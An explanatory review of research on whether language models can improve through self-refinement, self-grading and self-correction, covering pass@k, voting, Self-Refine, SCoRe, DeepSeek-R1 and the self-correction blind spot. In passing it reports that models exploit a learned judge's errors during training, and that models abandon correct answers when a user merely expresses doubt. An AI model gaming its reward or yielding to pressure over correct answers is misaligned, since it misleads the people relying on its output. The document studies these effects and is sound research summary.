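# Limits of iterative self-refinement and self-rewarding in language models

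## What is a model doing when it improves itself?

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, having learned from a large body of text which piece tends to come next. It can also comment on text, including its own, and researchers have tried to use those comments to improve its answers. In iterative self-refinement, a model reviews and rewrites its own answer one or more times. In self-rewarding, a model grades its own answers, and a training procedure then changes the model so that answers like the well-graded ones become more likely.

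Developers have mostly improved models with example answers written by experts, ratings from human readers, and problems with known solutions. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert data is expensive and hard to scale up, and that human feedback may stop being informative once a model matches the people who give it. If a model's own judgment could replace this outside material, its capability could grow with only computing time and a supply of questions. If not, every self-improvement loop depends on outside data or tests and improves the model only where people can supply them.

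The word "self" has two meanings in this literature. Yang and colleagues apply it to any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even if a separate program or a second model does the grading. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studies the narrower closed loop, in which the model gets unlabelled questions and has to produce every answer, grade and reward itself. A good result for a broader loop is no evidence that a closed loop would do as well.

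### One question, many answers

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to any question. Software generates an answer by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers.

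In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) reports testing ChatGPT in February 2025 on a small arithmetic problem. Five apples cost 15 dollars. A shopper buys six apples and two oranges, pays 50 dollars and gets 20 back. How much does one orange cost? Apples cost 3 dollars each, so six cost 18. The bill was 30, which leaves 12 for two oranges, or 6 each. ChatGPT answered 5 when asked for the answer without any reasoning, and 6 when asked to include the reasoning.

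Now suppose a weaker model answers 6 in 40 percent of samples (the numbers are invented). In 30 percent it answers 16, because it leaves out the change and treats the whole 50 dollars as spent. In 20 percent it answers 12, because it counts one orange instead of two. In the last 10 percent it answers something else.

The chance that a single sample is correct goes by the name pass@1, and here it is 40 percent. The chance that at least one of k samples is correct is pass@k. If each sample is right with probability p, and the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one problem

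pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 0.4, pass@5 is 92 percent and pass@10 is over 99 percent. In practice nobody knows p, and putting a measured success rate into the formula gives a pass@k estimate that is too low on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so an overestimate of p adds less than an equal underestimate takes away. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual remedy, which is to draw n samples, with n at least k, count the correct ones, and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k samples that include at least one correct sample.

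Researchers average pass@k over the problems in a benchmark, and this average can distinguish models with the same pass@1. A model that solves each problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50 percent. So does a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. At pass@10, the first model scores 99.9 percent and the second still scores 50 percent.

A high pass@k means that a model's samples are likely to include a right answer, but something still has to pick it out. The simplest method is to take a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem, ignored the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM model scored 56.5 percent when it always took the most likely next token and 74.4 percent with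 voting. A much smaller model, UL2, went from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. The method needs no extra training or known answers, and Lambert now lists it among the common practices for reasoning models, with DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 as examples. It is of little direct use for essays, because it needs answers that a program can count.

Voting can succeed even when the model is usually wrong. The imagined model fails on 60 percent of its samples, but its wrong samples are split among several answers, so the correct answer, 6, will almost certainly win a vote over a few hundred samples. If the shares of 6 and 16 were swapped, the vote would settle on 16, and adding samples would make that outcome more likely. Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten samples is correct, would still be 97 percent.

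### Rewriting and retraining

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the rewriting loop its standard form. A model first answers a question. One prompt then asks the same model for specific feedback on its answer, and another asks it to write a better version using that feedback. The cycle repeats until the feedback contains a stop signal or the loop reaches a set number of rounds (at most four in the paper's tests). Earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt. In one example, the model first writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then comments that this is slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which it uses in the rewritten program.

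The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its probabilities, stay fixed throughout this loop, so any improvement to one answer does not carry over to the next question.

Self-training changes the model's weights. The model samples answers to many questions, some procedure selects among them, and a training step updates the weights using the selected answers. The updated model then samples again. Both the gains and any mistakes that got through the selection carry over to new questions.

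Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are two of the three common ways to update the model. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a set of examples, here its own selected answers, and makes similar text more probable. Reinforcement learning gives each sampled answer a numerical reward and shifts the model toward answers with higher rewards. Hanada shows that the simplest version amounts to ordinary training on the model's own answers, each weighted by its reward. If every answer to a question earns the same reward, the model can't learn anything from comparing them. Lambert reports that many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time.

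Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, keeps the model close to a reference copy, and needs no separate model to predict rewards. Lambert lists Llama 3 and Tülu 3 among the models later trained with DPO or a variant.

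### Where the verdict comes from

Each of these methods relies on a judgment of answer quality that the method itself does not supply. That judgment can come from the model, another model or an external checker such as an answer key, a program test, a proof checker or an experiment.

A judge is a model that takes a question and an answer and returns a verdict, which can be a score or just the word "correct" or "incorrect". Qi and colleagues use the same model to answer and to judge, with different instructions for each. Because single verdicts are noisy, they collect several on each answer, accept the answer only if a large enough share of the verdicts agree, and then pair accepted answers with rejected ones for DPO. A model can also supply a reward without a written verdict, through the agreement among its samples or the probability it gave to its own answer. To measure what perfect verdicts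 would achieve, experimenters run the same loop with oracle labels, which are correct verdicts they supply themselves.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks sources of feedback by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they do not accept false proofs. Program tests come second. They are reliable but incomplete, since a faulty program can pass every test written for it. Model judges come third. The survey cites early work that found they agreed with people about 80 percent of the time but were biased toward longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output. A model's confidence in itself comes last. The survey reports that loops have improved models roughly in this order, though it calls this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. The most reliable checkers also cover the fewest tasks.

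Self-Refine's results were an early sign of how much the source of feedback matters. With GPT-4, refinement raised preference scores for dialogue responses from 25.4 to 74.6 percent, but accuracy on maths problems only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. Madaan and colleagues attributed the poor maths result to ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions, which was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. When an external source flagged the wrong answers, the maths gain exceeded 5 points. Chen and colleagues report that by 2026 almost every new refinement system in their survey took its critique from an external signal.

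### One problem through both loops

Suppose the imagined model's first draft of the oranges problem gives the answer 16. Apples cost 3 each, so six cost 18, which leaves 32 of the original 50, and half of 32 is 16. The draft leaves out the 20 dollars in change. In intrinsic self-correction, which is self-refinement with no outside information about whether the answer is right, the same model rereads this draft. It may find the omission and correct the answer to 6, or it may find no error in the arithmetic, which is correct, and keep 16. If the draft's answer is already 6, the review can raise a false objection and replace the right answer with a wrong one.

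A second model might catch the missing change if it interprets the question more accurately than the first. An external checker could be a few lines of code that calculate the total using the model's answer for the price of an orange and compare it with the 30 the shopper spent. Six apples at 3 each and two oranges at 16 each come to 50, so the program always rejects 16, and it never rejects the correct price of 6. The checker shows only that 16 is wrong, so the model still has to find the right price. Whoever writes the program must also understand the question. If the model that left out the change also writes the check, it may compare the total with 50 and accept 16. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in programming, where the tests a model writes for its own code can share the code's errors.

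In the training loop, ten samples contain on average four answers of 6, three of 16, two of 12 and one other answer. This example assumes for simplicity that the trained model produces exactly the mix of answers that survived selection, though real training is less tidy. Selecting with an answer key keeps only the four 6s, so the trained model gets this problem right every time. But selection depends only on the final number. A sample that reached 6 by dividing the bill of 30 by the 5 in the question would also be kept, and training would reinforce its bad reasoning along with the good.

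Now suppose the model grades its own answers and overlooks the change when grading, as it often does when answering. It rejects 12 and the stray but accepts 16. Seven samples survive, four of them right, so accuracy rises from 40 to 57 percent. Researchers call this 17-point gain from reweighting a model's answers by a judge's scores the generation-verification gap. But the share of 16 also rises, from 30 to 43 percent, and a second round with the same judge changes nothing, because the model now produces only answers that the judge accepts. Preference training doesn't correct the error either, because the judge accepts both 6 and 16, so no pair ranks one above the other.

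A second model with a different blind spot would do somewhat better here. If it catches the missing change but not the missing division, it keeps the 6s and the 12s, and accuracy reaches 67 percent. Keeping just the answers that both models accept would leave only the 6s. The loop would no longer be closed, since part of the improvement would come from what the second model had learned elsewhere.

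A majority vote can also decide which answer to train on. With enough samples, 6 wins the vote, and training on it raises the model's accuracy to 100 percent without an answer key or a judge. This effect, known as sharpening, only concentrates probability on an answer the model already favoured. If the shares of 6 and 16 were swapped, the same procedure would train the model to answer 16 every time, and its pass@10 on this problem would fall from 97 percent to zero.

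## Can a model correct its reasoning without being told it is wrong?

By 2022 researchers were already training models to critique and correct their own output. Two methods published in 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, needed no extra training, and their results looked promising. With GPT-4, Self-Refine raised the share of programs the model sped up from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. When the model had to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given words, the share of those words it included rose from 15 to 45 percent. Most of the gain came early. Madaan and colleagues found that average coverage across three models was 29.0 percent in the first draft, 40.3 after one round of feedback, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three. Maths was the exception, where Self-Refine produced almost no gain for any model.

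In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model makes a whole attempt at a task and an evaluator scores it. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently, and the note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The model usually keeps one to three notes, and its weights never change. In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, this agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 attempts, a gain of 22 percentage points over the same agent without notes. It gained 20 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On the HumanEval programming problems, GPT-4's score rose from 80 to 91 percent.

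All these gains depended on some outside signal. AlfWorld reports when a task is complete, and a hand-written rule caught attempts that kept repeating an action or ran past 30 steps. On HotpotQA, a program compared each answer with the correct one and gave the agent the result. On HumanEval, the model wrote its own tests, but an interpreter ran them. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60 percent with no revision, 68 percent with the full method, and 52 percent when Shinn and colleagues removed the tests. Without tests, the model could not detect when its program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke working code.

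Bad tests also made results worse. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the loop lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1 to 77.1 percent. There, about 16 percent of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval.

### Taking away the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (October 2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues ran a revision loop with and without the correct answers. The loop used three prompts, which asked for an answer, a review and a new answer. They tested it on GSM8K, HotpotQA (100 questions, with no access to Wikipedia) and CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They ran GPT-3.5 on all the questions but, to save money, ran GPT-4 on a random 200 from each of the two larger sets.

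In the oracle version, the experimenters checked each answer against the key and stopped the loop once an answer was correct, so the model could not abandon a correct answer. In the intrinsic version, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| Model and dataset | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With oracle labels |
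|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Without labels, no review improved on the first answer. GPT-4 had 191 of its 200 GSM8K questions right at first, then 183, then 178.

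Two of GPT-3.5's reviews of its own answers show how this happens. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of her guests won't come. The model subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, so it counted them twice. On review, it found the error and corrected its answer from $18 to $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and yogurts are sold at four for $5. The model correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt would cost $75. When asked to find problems with that answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation and changed the answer.

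The collapse on CommonSenseQA has a similar cause. Its wrong options are often loosely relevant to the question, and a request to find problems pushes the model toward one of them. The small recovery in the second round fits this explanation, since a model that moves away from its current answer will sometimes return to the correct one. The high oracle score is less impressive than it looks. Each question has five options, so a program that picked at random among the untried ones each time it was told its answer was wrong would fix half the errors in two tries on average, raising accuracy from 75.8 percent to about 88 percent.

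The wording of the request matters, because "Find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. When Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5 to 91.0 percent, a difference of one question in 200. So for the stronger models, the evidence that review fails to help with maths is better than the evidence that it does harm. The accuracy of Llama-2, a weaker open model, fell from 62.0 to 41.5 percent after two rounds even with the milder wording.

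Huang and colleagues also offer the intuition that if the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be the best the model can give, and a request for feedback adds no information about the question. But this reasoning would also rule out gains from voting among several sampled answers, which adds no information either and raised GPT-3.5 from 76.7 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K in the same paper. A single sample is often worse than what the model can do, so extra computation can help without outside information, though having the model review one answer was a poor use of that computation.

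### Why earlier results had looked better

Huang and colleagues attributed part of the earlier optimism about self-correction to experiments that relied on correct answers. Reflexion, in its HotpotQA tests, and a method called RCI both used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, but that answer isn't available in normal use.

Another problem was the number of answers each method used. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. An earlier paper had compared three debating copies with a vote among three answers, although the debate used more answers than that. On the full GSM8K test set, a vote among three answers scored 82.5 percent. Debate scored 83.2 percent with six answers and 83.0 with nine, so the second round did not improve the score. Voting scored 85.3 percent with six answers and 88.2 with nine.

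Some first prompts were also too weak. Self-Refine used a word-coverage task, CommonGen-Hard, with a first prompt that did not clearly require every given word to appear. The model received the full instructions only at the review stage, when the feedback prompt included a check for missing words. Huang and colleagues reran the original prompts with GPT-3.5, and review raised coverage from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they added a sentence to the first prompt requiring all the words, the first draft reached 81.8 percent in a single call, and the review procedure, which takes seven calls, lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

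Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same problems across a wider set of papers in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* Some of Self-Refine's prompts for first answers contained examples with the wrong target labels, while its feedback prompts were sound. In studies on removing harmful content, researchers often had not asked for a harmless answer initially. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found no major work in which a prompted model reliably improved its own best first answers on general tasks, though they report that training on large sets of feedback did enable self-correction.

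### How reliable a review has to be

A little arithmetic shows why a strong model has so much to lose. Let a be the share of answers that are right before a review. The review fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones. Accuracy afterwards is

a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f.

This is higher than a only if the answers fixed, (1 − a)f, outnumber the answers spoiled, ah. In other words, revision helps only if

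f/h > a/(1 − a).

When a model starts at 50 percent accuracy, reviewing its answers raises accuracy only if f, the share of wrong answers it fixes, exceeds h, the share of right answers it spoils. At 95.5 percent, where GPT-4 started on GSM8K, there are about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so f has to be more than 21 times h. A review that fixes a fifth of the errors would have to spoil fewer than one right answer in a hundred.

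If f and h stay the same from round to round, accuracy converges to f/(f + h), whatever it was at the start. Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and this limit by 1 − f − h. With f = 0.2 and h = 0.05, the limit is 80 percent, and each round leaves 75 percent of the previous gap.

| Reviews | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| 3 | 67.3 | 84.2 |
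| 5 | 72.9 | 82.4 |
| 10 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

The same reviewer improves one set of answers and damages the other.

These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that all wrong answers are equally easy to fix, that all right answers are equally easy to spoil, and that a review depends only on the current answer. In practice, the model probably fixes the easiest errors first, so f should fall in later rounds. Right answers that survive one review are probably safer in the next, so h should fall too.

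The constant-rate version still fits some data well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated both rates from a single review, and their predictions for later rounds stayed close to the measured accuracy over five rounds. In one test they gave Llama3-8B sets of starting answers that were anywhere from 0 to 100 percent right, and accuracy always settled at the same level. When an oracle protected the right answers, h was zero. The share of wrong answers is then multiplied by 1 − f each round, so accuracy approaches 100 percent, just as the chance that every sample is wrong shrinks with each extra sample in pass@k. The setup suited the theory because the model saw only its latest answer in each round, whereas in Self-Refine it sees the whole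 history.

Huang and colleagues' two GSM8K tests allow a rough estimate of f and h for GPT-4. With labels, GPT-4 fixed four of its nine wrong answers in two rounds, so f was about a quarter per round. If f was the same without labels, the first review must have spoiled about 5 percent of the right answers (h) to lower accuracy to 91.5 percent. That makes f about five times h, but it needed to be 21 times h to keep accuracy from falling. The same rates predict 88.7 percent accuracy after the second review, close to the measured 89.0 percent. This is only a consistency check, because the estimate uses just nine wrong answers.

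### Finding an error and fixing it

A low f could mean that the model doesn't find its errors, or that it finds them but can't correct them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of simple puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, except for one puzzle, where a program did most of the marking. The annotators had no special expertise and almost always agreed.

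The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five, correctly located the error or correctly reported that there was none in 52.9 percent of cases. Prompting a model to check every step lowered its accuracy on solutions without errors, because each extra check was another chance to raise a false alarm.

In the repair test, PaLM 2 was given the location of the first error in its own solution. The model discarded that step and everything after it, sampled up to eight replacements to find a different step, and then finished the solution. Depending on the puzzle, 18 to 44 percent of the wrong answers became right, and 0 to 11 percent of the right answers became wrong. The procedure was applied to some right answers because a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. With randomly chosen locations, only 5 to 22 percent of the wrong answers became right, and 7 to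 16 percent of the right answers became wrong.

Knowing the location clearly helped, but more than half of the wrong answers on every puzzle stayed wrong, so "can correct them" is a generous summary. Madaan and colleagues had found something similar when they read 35 of Self-Refine's failures in maths and code. The feedback pointed to the wrong place in 33 percent of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61 percent. The model got good feedback and failed to carry it out in only 6 percent. So a reviewer has to work out what is wrong with a step as well as find it.

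Even when the error's location is correct, the effect of correction depends on how accurate the model already is. On the object-tracking puzzle, correction fixed 44 percent of wrong answers (f = 0.44) and spoiled 6.7 percent of right ones (h = 0.067). Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50 to 68.6 percent, but would lower it from 99 to 92.8 percent. The break-even point is about 87 percent. However, their value for h comes from only 45 right answers, and a model that is right 99 percent of the time would presumably make fewer faulty steps, giving correction fewer chances to spoil a right answer.

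They also simulated error-finders of varying accuracy. On most of the puzzles, the gains on wrong answers outweighed the losses on right ones once the finder was correct about 60 to 70 percent of the time. GPT-4 was less accurate than that. So was a small model that they trained on four of the puzzles and tested on the fifth, although it usually beat a prompted PaLM 2 at finding errors.

### When a user expresses doubt

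In ordinary conversation, users often prompt a model to review its answer by asking whether it is sure. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, simulated 67,640 such exchanges with ten models and seven classification tasks. The simulated user challenged every answer, right or wrong, so a challenge did not indicate an error. The models changed their answers 46 percent of the time, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

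All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so they had some ability to detect their errors. That ability was too weak to improve accuracy, given how many of their initial answers were already right. GPT-4 changed 30.3 percent of its wrong answers and 10.4 percent of its right ones, a ratio of about three. Because its initial accuracy averaged 88.4 percent, it needed a ratio of nearly eight to avoid losing accuracy, even if every wrong answer it changed became right. Under that assumption, it would have gained about 3.5 points and lost about 9. Its measured net loss was 6.4 points.

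Some of this drop in accuracy comes from deference to the user and has little to do with reasoning. Asking "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered the models' accuracy by 7 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a model's ability to check its work than the tests with neutral review prompts. A model that never changed its answers would lose no accuracy here, but Laban and colleagues warn against training models to do this because they would also ignore users who were right.

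### Where rewriting did help

Refinement had its clearest successes with style. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review, the paper's own authors, judging blind, preferred Self-Refine's refined version in 75 percent of cases and the direct answer in 21 percent. For dialogue the split was 48 to 20, with the rest undecided. The refined texts also did well against four separate first drafts from ChatGPT, so the benefit did not come just from having more attempts.

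Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a model can often tell whether a reply is inappropriate or has the wrong tone, even when it can't tell whether a line of reasoning is valid. Tasks judged on tone or appropriateness also have many good answers, so a rewrite is less likely to turn a success into a failure. In the arithmetic above, these tasks have a high f and a low h.

Specific feedback works better than general feedback. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2 with detailed feedback, 31.2 with a general instruction to improve and zero with no feedback. Improving one quality can also worsen another. In one run of an acronym-writing task, successive versions scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The score dropped at the third version because that acronym was harder to spell and pronounce than the second. For this task, Self-Refine therefore scores every version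 and returns the best one.

Explicit constraints are another favourable case, because the model can check them one at a time. It can compare a sentence with a list of required words without judging whether an argument holds. A clear first prompt may achieve most of that gain with less computation, as it did on CommonGen-Hard. Kamoi and colleagues give a better example, which is questions that ask for a list, such as politicians born in New York. A model may include some wrong names when it writes the whole list, but it can then check each name by asking separately where that person was born.

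## Has training for reasoning fixed self-correction?

Training for reasoning has partly fixed self-correction. Models trained on problems with known answers now catch many of their own mistakes as they reason, which models in 2023 rarely did when prompted to correct themselves. The skill came from external feedback, in the form of correct answers supplied during training, although the model later uses it without that feedback. It works best on errors that an experimenter has planted and on tasks where an answer is easy to check. Asking a model to review a finished answer still lowers accuracy in many settings.

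### Learning to revise from an answer key

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to improve on its first answer without being told whether it was correct. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a set of competition math problems. Before training, asking the model to look for errors lowered its accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 percent.

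They first collected cases in which the model had corrected a wrong answer, and fine-tuned it on them. The fine-tuned model changed right answers as well as wrong ones, and review still lowered its accuracy, from 55.4 to 41.2 percent. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right prevented most of the damage but also halved the corrections, so review raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. Another version, trained on wrong answers paired with right ones and on examples of right answers staying right, never corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. The stored examples also contained mistakes the model had made before training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting those and worse at correcting the new ones it was making.

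Reinforcement learning avoids this second problem because the model practises on its current errors. But a simple version of it still produced a model that seldom changed its answer. A model can earn the full reward on the training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it, so the reward does not favour learning to revise.

The method that worked, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only a correct second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The first answers therefore keep their errors, and the model can earn more only by improving on them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second,

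bonus = α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. Fixing an answer earns α, spoiling one costs α, and leaving its correctness unchanged earns nothing extra.

The table gives the results as percentages of all test problems. The programming model was Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| Test | First answer right | Right after review | Fixed | Spoiled |
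|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

In maths, reviewing answers lowered the model's score by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after. The model had mostly learned when to leave an answer alone: spoiling fewer right answers accounted for 14.4 points of the improvement, and fixing more wrong ones for only 1.2. In programming, most of the change came from fixing more wrong answers.

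Kumar and colleagues found that training a model to solve problems better did not by itself make it better at reviewing its answers. After training on single attempts, the model got 61.8 percent of problems right on its first try, but only 59.4 percent after reviewing its answers. The researchers trained only one round of revision, so the results don't show whether a third or fourth attempt would help.

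The model wrote every answer in its training data, which the paper describes as entirely self-generated, but an answer key or program tests determined every reward. The method is therefore self-training with an external checker rather than a closed loop.

### Checking before the answer is finished

SCoRe's model revises its answer when prompted. A reasoning model checks its work earlier, in the long working it writes before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports how this behaviour emerged in R1-Zero, which was trained without worked examples of reasoning.

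For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared the final answers with the key, or ran the code against tests, and also gave some reward for following the required layout. Each answer's reward r was then rescaled against its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and layout doesn't affect the reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the whole text of the right answers more likely, including any passage where the model questioned a step and redid it. An answer that recovers from a mistake gets the same reward as one that was right throughout. If the model abandons a right answer for a wrong one, training makes the text containing that change less likely.

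On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its written reasoning grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned judge for these reasoning tasks because it had found that models tend to exploit a judge's errors during large-scale training.

It is hard to say how much of that gain came from self-checking, because the same training also improves a model's first attempt at a problem. *First Try Matters* (2025) identified where eight reasoning models first reached a candidate answer in their written reasoning. Most of the reflections after that point confirmed the answer. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2 percent of the total, and the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. However, the count starts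 at the first complete answer, so it excludes errors that a model corrects partway through a calculation.

### The same error under a different label

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) distinguished these cases by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. When a user said that 1 + 1 is 3, one model explained that the answer is 2, but when its own reply began with the same claim, it ended the reply without correcting it.

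Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the user made the error and 20 percent when it appears to have made the error itself, its blind spot is 75 percent. A score of zero means the model does equally well in both cases.

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. The tests included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school maths solutions with planted errors, and 448 solutions with errors that language models had actually made. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7 percent of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8 percent, compared with 84.3 percent in reasoning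 mode. Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot or none, so they no longer overlook errors in their own text as earlier models did, at least when the errors are planted.

Every item in these tests contains an error, so adding "Wait" is always appropriate. In ordinary use, the word would also follow correct answers, and the 2023 results with review prompts suggest that a model would then abandon some of them.

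Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In ordinary fine-tuning sets, the median example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two sets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 of them, respectively. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets cut its blind spot by 76 percent. Over 98 percent of the examples were not about maths, though most of the test problems were, so the model had apparently learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new maths.

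The label also changes the model's internal activity. Tsui measured the average difference in this activity between the two conditions in two small models. Shifting the activity toward the "user's error" state made the models correct their own errors more often. "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar effect with a different design. They put a wrong claim in a model's working, then repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim in its own maths working but rejected it 86.7 percent of the time when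 it appeared as a memory. Each combination had only 30 problems, and repeating a claim also draws attention to it. A follow-up on one model attributed part of the rise to setting the claim apart and part to the label. Relabelling improved final accuracy little, because the models often reached the right answer anyway without mentioning the mistake.

Petrova and Vejsiu (July 2026) propose a mathematical explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's internal state that grows or shrinks as the model generates text. A number ρ measures the growth, and they argue that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also argue that a word such as "Wait" restores correction if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But that threshold is zero or negative whenever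 ρ is 1 or more, so any word with any effect should work wherever there is a blind spot. Tsui found that "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait". The theory also relies on the assumption that a user's error enters as fixed text and the model's own error does not, but both were fixed text in Tsui's experiment. The training-data explanation has much better support.

### Corrections that never appear in the working

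Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied silent recovery by inserting a wrong calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a reasoning model's working and letting the model continue. In one case the working carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the final answer was still the correct $18.

Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, often recovered silently, reaching the right answer while leaving the planted error in their working. They did this in 55 to 78 percent of runs on grade-school problems and 41 to 59 percent on harder MATH problems. They openly corrected the error in under 6 percent of the grade-school runs. Qwen3-4B made open corrections more often, in 42.7 percent of grade-school runs and 81.9 percent of MATH runs. Silent recovery also occurred on newly written problems,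 so memorised answers do not explain it.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a philosophy paper from November 2026, argues from evidence of this kind that a model can contain information about its errors, and sometimes act on it, without that information affecting how it assesses its own reasoning. The paper cites work in which models' stated confidence did not guide their decisions about when to abstain from answering. A written self-critique is therefore an incomplete test of which errors a model can detect.

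Tests with planted errors make all these abilities look larger than they are in normal use. When Phan and colleagues did not alter the models' reasoning, at most 1.9 percent of problems combined wrong reasoning with a right answer. That figure came from the 8-billion-parameter model, which reasoned wrongly on 17.5 percent of the problems and so recovered about one time in nine. Tsui also took errors that models had made and missed and moved them into a user's message, where the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Planted errors are probably easier to catch because the model usually would not have made them, so it can recognize them as wrong, while its own errors more often come from a misunderstanding that also affects its review.

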